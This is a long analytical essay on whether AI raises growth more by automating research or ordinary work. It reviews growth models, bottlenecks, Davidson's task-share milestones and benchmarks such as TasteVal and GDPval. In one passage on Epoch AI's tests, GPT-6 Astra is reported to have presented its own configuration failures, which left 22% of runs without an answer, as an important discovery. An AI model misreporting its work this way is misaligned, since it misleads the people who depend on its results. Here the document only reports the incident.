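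The benefits of research also take longer to arrive. The gain from 3 million AI researchers builds up gradually, like the gain from doubling research in the earlier example. It passes the 2% gain from ordinary work in about the second year, or the ninth if discoveries take the average 6.5 years to reach the market. With 300 million AI researchers, Charles Jones's formula implies that productivity growth would jump from 1% a year to 101%. That isn't believable, because clinical trials and long experiments would take up much of the time however many researchers were available.

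### When the number of AI workers keeps growing

Using AI workers for either research or ordinary work has a one-time effect if their number rises once and then stays the same. But people can spend the extra output on building more AI workers, which they can't do with human workers.

Suppose the number of AI workers grows by 10% a year and they already greatly outnumber people. If all of them do research, productivity grows by 0.3 × 10% = 3% a year, which fits the "few percentage points" that Erdil and Barnett concede. If all of them do ordinary work and capital grows at the same rate, output grows by 10% a year, because twice as many workers with twice as much equipment produce about twice as much, even without new ideas.

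Erdil and Barnett's strongest argument is that once AI can do ordinary work, investment can sustain economic growth by itself. Growth has depended on ideas because investment in machines alone runs into diminishing returns. A bakery gains little from a tenth oven if the number of bakers stays the same. Once AI can do the baker's job, the owner can buy AI labor along with the oven and avoid those diminishing returns. Erdil and Barnett also expect the larger economy to become more productive as people and machines learn from experience, and they think growth could become ten or more times faster than it is today.

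The argument holds only if AI and robots can do nearly all ordinary work. If a fifth of the work still needs people, investment runs into diminishing returns again.

### What companies would choose

Erdil and Barnett also predict that most AI systems will earn their revenue from ordinary tasks. Companies keep only part of the benefit from their research, so they have less reason to use AI for it than its value to society would justify.

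This is probably right as a prediction, but it is weak evidence of which use is more valuable. The same incentives lead companies to hire too few human researchers. If companies also assign too few AI workers to research, AI's revenue will understate the value of research, just as researchers' wages do. A government that wanted more research could subsidise research done by AI, as most governments already do for research done by humans.

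### Research as a set of tasks

So far, each AI worker could do a researcher's entire job. Benjamin Jones's 2025 model deals with the more realistic case in which AI can do some research tasks and not others. (Charles Jones, whose growth model gives the elasticity of about 0.3, is a different economist.)

In this model, a research team has a fixed budget and a list of tasks, such as choosing a question, building a prototype and running a test. Machines, which here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI systems, already do some of these tasks. The team assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and divides its budget to make progress as fast as possible.

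Jones's main example uses a harmonic mean to represent the bottlenecks between tasks, which is the right average when tasks have to happen one after another. If you drive half the distance of a journey at 30 miles an hour and the other half at an almost infinite speed, your average speed is only about 60, because the slow half still takes just as long.

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and everything else the remaining third. Jones starts by treating that whole third as spending on machines. With a harmonic mean, the human tasks also take up two thirds of the time needed for each unit of progress. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The time falls to two thirds of what it was, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. The team no longer has to spend anything on machines, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people, who get through the human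 tasks 1.5 times as fast. The total is:

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

Unlimited machine intelligence therefore makes progress only 2.25 times as fast if it does only what machines already do. Even this figure is too high, because much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that no AI can replace. If AI can improve only half of that spending, progress is at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast.

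### How much AI has to take over

To get past these limits, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. Jones's general formula is:

speed-up = (s × (1 − h × (1 − a)) ÷ (a × m^b) + h × (1 − s))^(−1/b)

Here s is machines' share of research spending, a is the share of tasks machines already do, m is how many times more productive machines become, and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. The exponent b measures the strength of bottlenecks and equals 1 minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so b is also 0.5. Jones sets s at a third and a at a half, which simplifies the formula to:

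speed-up = 9 ÷ ((2 − h) ÷ √m + 2h)²

The table shows how many times faster progress becomes.

| Human tasks AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as the threshold for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. However intelligent AI is, it can't reach that threshold until it has taken over about half of human research tasks (exactly 53%, according to the formula). Beyond that point, the productivity gain needed falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI does 60% of the tasks, machines need to become about 100 times more productive, but if it does 80%, they need to become only about 10 times more productive.

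The bottom left of the table shows the case where AI takes over every human task but is, on average, no better at those tasks than researchers' existing machines are at theirs. Progress is then only 2.25 times as fast, because a laboratory gains only to the extent that the machines do more per dollar than the people they replace.

These thresholds depend on the elasticity. If it is two thirds instead of 0.5, AI needs to take over only about 30% of human tasks before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible. If it is one third, AI needs to take over 68%.

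The model also holds the research budget fixed. If AI doubles what a laboratory achieves per dollar, governments and companies have good reason to spend more, and any increase would add to the speed-ups in the table.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones relies partly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields of science and invention. In the typical field, a team's results were close to a harmonic mean of its members' abilities, so weaker members influenced the results more than stronger ones did. This evidence is suggestive, but the study measured how well one person can make up for another, not whether abundant AI can make up for scarce laboratory work.

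Jones also points to research tools that already far outperform people. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him his entire life, but his computer does it in a minute. Regressions are a large part of what economists do, yet our understanding of the economy hasn't advanced thousands of times faster. Similarly, AI can now predict the shape of a protein almost instantly, but designing a drug still requires a long series of experiments.

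I expect a defender of rapid progress to answer that each of these tools does one job, whereas AI might do most of them.

Jones's model gives the same answer. A tool that is infinitely good at one task leaves the others unchanged, and the table shows how quickly the limits rise as AI takes over more of the tasks.

Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work in those fields is thinking. Even a superhuman AI might bring only a modest improvement in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the time.

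### The double bottleneck

Faster research in one field doesn't speed up the whole economy by the same amount. People need food, housing, transport and medical care, and can't easily replace one with more of another. The industries that improve slowly therefore limit overall growth, just as slow tasks limit research within each field. Jones calls these two limits a "double bottleneck".

Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1% to 10% a year in industries that account for half of all spending, and leaves it at 1% in the other half. The elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5. At first, the economy's productivity grows by the average of the two rates, 5.5%. But the faster-growing industries' products keep getting cheaper, and their share of spending falls.

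| Years from now | Fast half's share of spending | Overall productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 11% | 2.0% |

After fifty years, half the economy is still improving ten times as fast as it used to, but overall growth is only twice its old rate. A tenfold rise in growth requires faster research in nearly every industry, including those that have changed little in decades, such as construction and restaurants.

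Discoveries also get harder to find. In Charles Jones's model with β = 3, if AI made research ten times as productive in every field at once, productivity growth would jump from 1% a year to 10%, then fall to about 3% within ten years. Productivity would end up 2.15 times as high as it would have been otherwise. AI would have to keep improving rapidly to sustain 10% growth. Benjamin Jones likewise expects the long-run effect on economic growth to be smaller than the initial one.

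He thinks AI could matter without being transformative. If it raised growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times. Growth would be 1.44 times as fast, which is the limit if AI improves only half of what machines already do. But because discoveries get harder to find, sustaining even that growth rate would require repeated improvements in AI.

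### Bottlenecks in ordinary work

Ordinary work has bottlenecks too, so bottlenecks alone don't favour it over research. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, their rough measure of the work a person could do remotely with a computer. This work accounts for a third of GDP, but with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, output would rise by only 18%.

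That figure is too low as a forecast because it is based on the replaced workers staying idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be closer to 50%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 50% even if none of them moved. Still, these gains are modest for a technology that does half of the world's work for free.

Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on automation being very broad. In the example with 300 million AI workers, output quadrupled because the AI workers could do every job. If they could do only office work, the economy would soon have more office work than it could use.

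### Automating both at once

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined the two kinds of automation in a 2017 paper. They drew on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease", in which the activities hardest to improve come to dominate the economy's costs. They concluded that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They also noted that explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is possible if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for ideas.

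Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this with a model that contains a feedback loop. Automation raises output, part of that output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Tasks that still need people, which they call weak links, slow the loop. They simulate the model under two assumptions about how fast machines will improve.

In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version of the paper, this makes income per person in 2060 only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its old rate, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. These figures appear to be slightly higher, at 15% and 2.6%, in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk Charles Jones gave in May.

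The other assumption is that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points a year. In the March version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so by that point the model no longer usefully describes the economy.

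*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, reports that the updated forecast for this faster case is 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor considers the model too cautious and expects growth of at least 30% by then. The disagreement is mostly about robots. Jones and Tonetti think people may keep doing tasks such as rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for several decades, while Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, how much they used to limit growth hardly matters.

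### How much weight the forecast can bear

The slow forecast is fairly stable for the next few decades but very unstable after that. In the January 2026 version, the gain in income by 2060 was 19%, fairly close to the later figures of 13% and 15%. For about 75 years, it also makes almost no difference whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or lose all of them.

In the longer run, nearly everything depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If output rises by 1%, the extra research it pays for eventually raises output per person by a further Φ%. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate:

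long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With historical rates of improvement, Φ is 0.95. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1% × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and if it were 1 or more, there would be no steady rate. No one can measure Φ precisely enough to choose between these possibilities, especially since it depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. In the computer-industry case, Φ is about 2.

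*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

None of this settles whether it is better to automate research or ordinary work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mixture of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI always automates both to the same extent. The model can't show what would happen if AI automated only one of them.

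### Research as AI's most important effect

In *AI in Research & Development*, an April talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) said that AI's influence on research "arguably" becomes its most important economic effect. His reason was that Americans' incomes are 18 to 20 times what they were in 1870, mainly because people found new ways of doing things. The trip from Illinois to California once took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes five hours by plane, an improvement that more wagons could not have produced.

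In the same talk, he warned that bottlenecks make a radical acceleration of research less likely than some people suggest. Research could still be the most important way AI raises living standards, because even a small increase in growth adds up to a great deal over a century.

Jones also gave a reason to be more hopeful about the double bottleneck. Past technology improved farming and manufacturing the most, so services such as law, insurance and medicine took up a growing share of spending. AI may be well suited to these services because much of the work is thinking and writing, so it could improve some of the industries that have been holding growth back.

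His view and Erdil and Barnett's apply to different stages of AI, so they conflict less than they seem to. While AI workers are scarce or can do only part of most jobs, an extra one is likely to be worth more in research than in other work. In the earlier example, this holds for roughly the first 9 million to 45 million AI workers, depending on the assumptions and ignoring the delay before discoveries raise output. Beyond that, it is better to use some in research and some in other work. With 300 million AI workers, an elasticity of 0.3 and enough capital for everyone, the best division puts about 90 million in research and 210 million in other work. Output then rises almost ninefold, compared with about fourfold if they all do research or all do other work.

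## Whether AI automates research before ordinary work

The AI workers in the examples so far could do any job, and the only choice was where to put them. Real AI systems gain abilities unevenly, so they may become able to do most research years before or after they can do most other work.

A milestone based on the share of wages earned by tasks AI can do tracks research only if AI takes over research and other work at the same pace. Suppose AI can do tasks that earn 20% of all wages. Research earns only 3%, so AI might be able to do no research and 20.6% of other work, or all research and 17.5% of other work. A survey of ordinary jobs could hardly distinguish these two cases.

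### The case that research comes late

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. Their argument, in an article for Epoch AI, starts with the 14 tasks that O\*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists and scores by importance. For each task, they asked whether AI could do it by abstract reasoning alone, meaning work with language, logic and mathematics, including coding and writing reports.

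They guessed that it could do six of the 14: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, conferring with health officials and advising doctors. Of these, only standardising dosages is among the five most important tasks, which also include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the six tasks' share only slightly, from 43% to 40%.

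Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need skilled computer use, and those that need a person physically present. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things or managing long, complicated projects. Since many routine jobs demand less, they expect AI to displace workers across many industries well before it greatly speeds up science.

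The distinction between abstract reasoning and other research tasks made sense in early 2025, but it matters less now because AI agents can write code, run it and work on a project for days. Physical work is still a serious obstacle to automating research, but most researchers do less of it than medical scientists do, and many work on software.

The comparison is also uneven, because it is between automating research completely and automating many, but not all, ordinary jobs. The last few tasks in a medical scientist's job may be very hard for AI, but so may the last few in a nurse's or an electrician's.

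### The case that AI research comes early

Critics of this view mostly have AI research in mind. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing one saves a lot of money, which matters if the best AI systems are expensive to run. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model.

AI research also faces few of the rules that protect human jobs in medicine or law. Failure does less harm in AI research than in surgery, because a laboratory can throw away 99 bad ideas and keep the good one. And AI companies understand the work, own years of records of how their staff did it, and can use a new system themselves without finding a customer.

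Some of these reasons don't apply to other research. A failed experiment on a small AI model takes a few hours of computing, but a failed clinical trial can take years. Drug companies also face a lot of regulation.

In a 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson estimated how much of AI research AI would be doing by the time it could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value. "Readily" meant that a business could profitably hand over the task with less than a year of reorganisation. Davidson's conservative guess was that AI would by then do 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making progress about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess was 40%, making it 1.8 times as fast. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, he suggested 40% or 50%.

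The speed-ups are close to what simple arithmetic gives. If AI does 40% of the work and people spread their time over the other 60%, they finish in 60% of the time, which is about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

Davidson gave similar reasons to those above, and added that AI developers have a lot of code to train on and that AI research needs little contact with the physical world. Automating research first strongly affected his forecasts. He gave a 50% chance that AI would go from performing 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to performing 100% in under three years. He gave only about a 30% chance that it would go from 20% to 100% of AI research that quickly, because that period would start earlier, when AI was contributing less to its own progress.

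His guess is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's prediction. AI could do 40% of AI research when it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, and still be unable to replace a medical scientist until it has taken over most office jobs. AI research is also a small part of all research. Davidson estimated spending on AI software research at about $20 billion a year, roughly 2% of what the US spent on all R&D in 2023, though that spending has grown since his estimate.

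### Mathematics and AI experiments

By late 2026, AI's lead in pure mathematics is clear. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. VP ≠ VNP is related to the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s.

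Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof line by line. But few researchers are mathematicians, and most research can't be checked automatically.

AI research falls in between, since it needs experiments but can run them on computers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design these experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight new tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI being tested proposed each experiment, and a separate AI coder wrote the program and ran it on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the same tasks with the same coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

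The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. This roughly means it needed 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40 hours. Because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The trend is clearer, with the leading models' efficiency doubling every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

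However, improvement in the quality of the final results didn't accelerate. The score of the models' best solution after the full 40 hours doubled about every 15 months throughout. AI has quickly become much faster at matching a good human answer, but it has improved more slowly at beating one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality. Most of the better ones combined published methods, some modified a method, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained nothing new either, so a few days of work on a well-defined task may not require invention. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof introduces a completely new construction, which makes it hard to believe that AI models are generally unable to invent.

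A more serious limitation is that the tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The comparison is unfair to the model, because the experts had been able to see their scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. But the models also made mistakes that would matter more in messier work. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

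Data from inside AI companies suggest that real research is much harder for AI than tests imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimates extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's finding from its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

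### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gave every participant a problem to solve. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and AI seems weaker at this.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals in four areas of computing with the papers that researchers later wrote. The proposals fell well short of the human work, and were weaker in their concrete approach than in their general direction.

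*IdeaTaste* gives higher scores to proposals that resemble what people did next, so an excellent but unusual idea could score badly. Researchers also disagree with each other. Anthropic built a test from AI safety researchers' choices between pairs of proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices only 77% of the time. Human judgement is therefore an imprecise standard, although the results do suggest that people still contribute most at the start of a project.

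### Has AI research already sped up?

AI is improving faster, as we would expect if it were doing much of the work of AI research. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, using its own code as the text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

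Faster progress may have causes other than AI. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers one explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it succeeded, around March 2026, two years of human research produced its gains all at once, and the company then moved quickly to larger training runs. This explanation fits the timing of the jump, though gw doesn't claim to have shown that it is the cause.

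Loss also leaves out much of what AI researchers do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Tom Davidson thinks AI is responsible for a good part of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he estimates that extra work by AI has already made AI research about twice as fast. By the simple arithmetic above, that would mean AI does about half of the work.

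Erdil and Barnett had doubted that AI could speed up its own development this way for long, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. They noted that labour and equipment in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. If researchers and computing power were equally poor substitutes, AI that improved its own software would run short of computing power before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson argues that a doubling shows computing power is not yet a severe bottleneck, though it could still become one later.

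A more direct approach is to list the tasks of AI research and see which ones AI can do. O\*NET describes tasks too vaguely for this. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost the whole job. The same vagueness weakens Erdil and Barnett's ratings, since one of their 14 tasks is to study human and animal health.

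Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI R&D into more than 60 narrower tasks in six categories, one of which is running things, such as watching a training run for problems and keeping large groups of chips working. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from start to finish with little or no human help. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises.

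They call the ratings subjective and hope that others will improve them. Even a perfect list would have limits, because AI may not need to do every task that people do. For example, human researchers write memos to tell colleagues what happened, but AI systems could share results in other ways.

### Research that needs a laboratory

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that used to need specialised AI. Proteins made from the designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. Specialised models still helped supply protein sequences and choose candidates.

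About 11% of the protein designs bound to their targets, according to the UA.News report *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A laboratory therefore has to make and test about nine designs to find one that binds. Binding is only the first of many tests a new drug has to pass.

AI could reduce the need for experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to predict an AI experiment's score from its description and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030. Living cells are probably harder to predict than small AI models, so biology laboratories are likely to need real experiments for longer.

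How far AI has progressed in automating research as a whole depends on how much research people do on computers. The official categories of basic research, applied research and development don't separate computer work from laboratory work. Companies do much of their research on software, but health research often needs laboratories or patients.

The missing number matters a lot. Suppose AI can do half of computer-based research, as Davidson's estimate for AI research implies, and a tenth of research that needs physical experiments.

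| Share of research done on computers | Share of all research AI can do |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 42% |

The first of these assumptions is generous, because AI research has advantages that other computer-based research may lack. The tenth is only an illustration.

### What AI can do in ordinary jobs

AI has also improved very quickly at ordinary computer work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

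This counts against the idea that automation is advancing quickly in research but not in ordinary work. It also allows a rough comparison with the table above. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people could do about half of all paid work remotely. If AI can do 41% of that half and none of the rest, it can do about 21% of ordinary work. The share of research it can do could then be slightly smaller or much larger, depending mainly on how much research needs a laboratory.

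The 21% is probably too high, because a freelance project is more self-contained than most jobs. The client has already decided what needs doing and written it down. An employee often has to work that out, using unrecorded knowledge of the organisation.

In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tested AI on three tasks from the staff's own work, as described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). AI built a working web page for a complicated economic model, but the results were wrong. It drafted an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The dullest task, copying a finished article onto two websites, went worst. One agent couldn't reliably copy and paste, and another made up the footnotes.

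Tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for AI. In early 2026, routine computer work was harder for AI than much of the coding that researchers do, which is some evidence against the prediction that routine jobs will be automated first.

By October, Epoch AI had expanded the test to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other AI models, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models.

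Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had handed it in, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The value to an employer can rise suddenly once AI's work is good enough to use without revision. AI had already reached that point with simple charts. Fable 5.1 usually got them right at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and began to automate it in its daily work.

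*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

Much of Epoch AI's own work is research, so these results apply to both research and ordinary work. The same weaknesses appear in designing a chart and in planning a study, which is some reason to expect AI to improve at both kinds of work together, at least when the work is done on a computer.

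### Ability and use

AI's ability to do a task doesn't mean that businesses use it for that task. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing companies, the share is above 60%. These figures don't measure how much work AI does, since a company counts as a user whether it has handed over a whole department's work or just a few emails.

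The gap between what AI can do and how much it is used is an old problem for AI tests. GPT-5.2 matched human professionals on OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers realistic tasks from many occupations. Yet Epoch AI noted in a February article that AI's effects on the economy were still muted.

In 2023, Davidson expected this gap. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He thought companies would take around ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because they are slow to reorganise, workers resist and people hesitate to hand over important decisions. He also thought AI companies might withhold systems from ordinary customers for a while and use them to build better AI.

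He expected much shorter delays in AI research, where developers can change how they work as soon as a new model is ready. A drug laboratory also has to change its equipment and satisfy regulators. AI research is therefore likely to be automated before ordinary work, with a wider gap between the two in actual use than in what AI is able to do. Laboratory research may be automated no earlier than ordinary work.

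## What milestones weighted by tasks or wages measure and miss

Because AI may take over research well before or well after other work, it matters how heavily a milestone counts research. Some milestones weight every task by pay, some use pay only to choose which jobs to test, and some cover all work at once.

### Davidson's share of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson defines his milestone most fully in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). It covers cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes working out what is wrong and deciding how to fix it. Each task gets a weight:

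weight = pay people earn while doing the task ÷ pay people earn for all work

If someone earns $40 an hour and spends a quarter of their time on paperwork, $10 of each hour's pay counts towards paperwork. AI reaches the 20% milestone when it can readily do tasks whose weights add up to 0.2. For his main forecasts, Davidson also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

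He uses 2020 pay for the weights throughout, because tasks tend to lose importance in the economy once machines do them cheaply, as happened with growing food. If he updated the weights every year, AI's score could fall as AI took over more work.

Davidson wanted one number for the combined abilities of all AI systems, which ordinary tests can't provide because each covers a narrow set of problems. He also wanted to separate what AI can do from its effect on the economy, which regulation or a shortage of equipment could delay for years.

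Davidson also gives a stricter definition, in which a task's weight is the percentage rise in GDP from doing 1% more of it. The two definitions agree if pay reflects what work adds to output, as Hulten's theorem assumes. That assumption fails for research because much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Davidson partly avoids the problem by giving research tasks separate weights, which measure how much each task adds to the rate of progress. But the headline percentage for the whole economy still weights research by researchers' pay.

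Davidson acknowledges several other weaknesses. People will invent new tasks, so AI that could do everything people did in 2020 might not be able to do everything they do later. AI may also create new ways of working that don't replace any existing task. The measure doesn't account for tasks becoming easier to automate when machines already do the tasks around them. Nobody can measure the percentage precisely, since that would mean judging the tasks in every job one by one. Davidson suggests that a sceptic could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale running from the AI of 2023 to AI that can do everything.

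### Counting tasks in O\*NET

Economists who judge tasks one by one usually start from O\*NET, the US survey of occupations, which lists 18,796 tasks for 923 occupations, or about 20 each. A simple count of these tasks would be a poor measure because it would give an occupation more weight the more finely O\*NET divides its work. Medical scientists have 14 tasks, or 0.07% of the list, and an occupation with a hundred times as many workers would have the same share if it also had 14 tasks. Most studies therefore weight the tasks by pay or employment.

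In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) split the tasks further, into 23,850 pieces. "Diagnose and repair heating systems", for example, combines thinking that AI might do with physical work that it can't. They had three AI models rate each piece on how much reasoning it takes, how much physical ability it takes, and how far laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. The standard was whether AI could at least halve the time a worker spends on the work, which is much easier than replacing the worker.

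By this measure, 40.2% of US working time goes on tasks within AI's reach. These tasks need no physical work, face no serious legal or professional barrier, and require at most the judgement of an ordinary competent worker. Professional standards, laws and the need for a morally responsible human block AI from tasks that take up another 19.6% of working time.

The 40.2% leaves out most of the thinking that makes research valuable. The scale has five levels of reasoning, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga treat only the lowest three as within AI's reach. The top two are expert synthesis, which only a specialist can do, and discovery, which produces knowledge that other people can use. The figure would therefore include a researcher's routine coding but not a new theory.

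Putting the five levels in a fixed order also suggests that AI will reach discovery last, which has already proved wrong in mathematics. AI produced proofs of famous open conjectures in late 2026, but that same year it failed to reliably copy an article onto two websites for Epoch AI.

### OpenAI's "economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes no measure of value and no threshold for "most". If value is measured by pay, AI could meet the definition without being able to do any research.

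The company's GDPval test comes closest to a measurement. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. This produced 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. A later model, GPT-5.2, reached parity with the professionals.

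Pay affects which occupations are in the test, but not how much each one counts. The 220 tasks that experts grade include five from every occupation, so a large occupation has no more influence on the score than a small one. Selecting occupations by total pay also underrepresents research, because many scientific occupations are too small to rank near the top of their sector.

GDPval specifies exactly what the AI should produce, which makes the work easier than most real jobs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. A researcher with a new question has even less guidance than those shortened instructions gave.

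OpenAI has not always published a GDPval score for its newest models, and it gave none for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that this left it unclear whether Astra met the economic part of OpenAI's definition.

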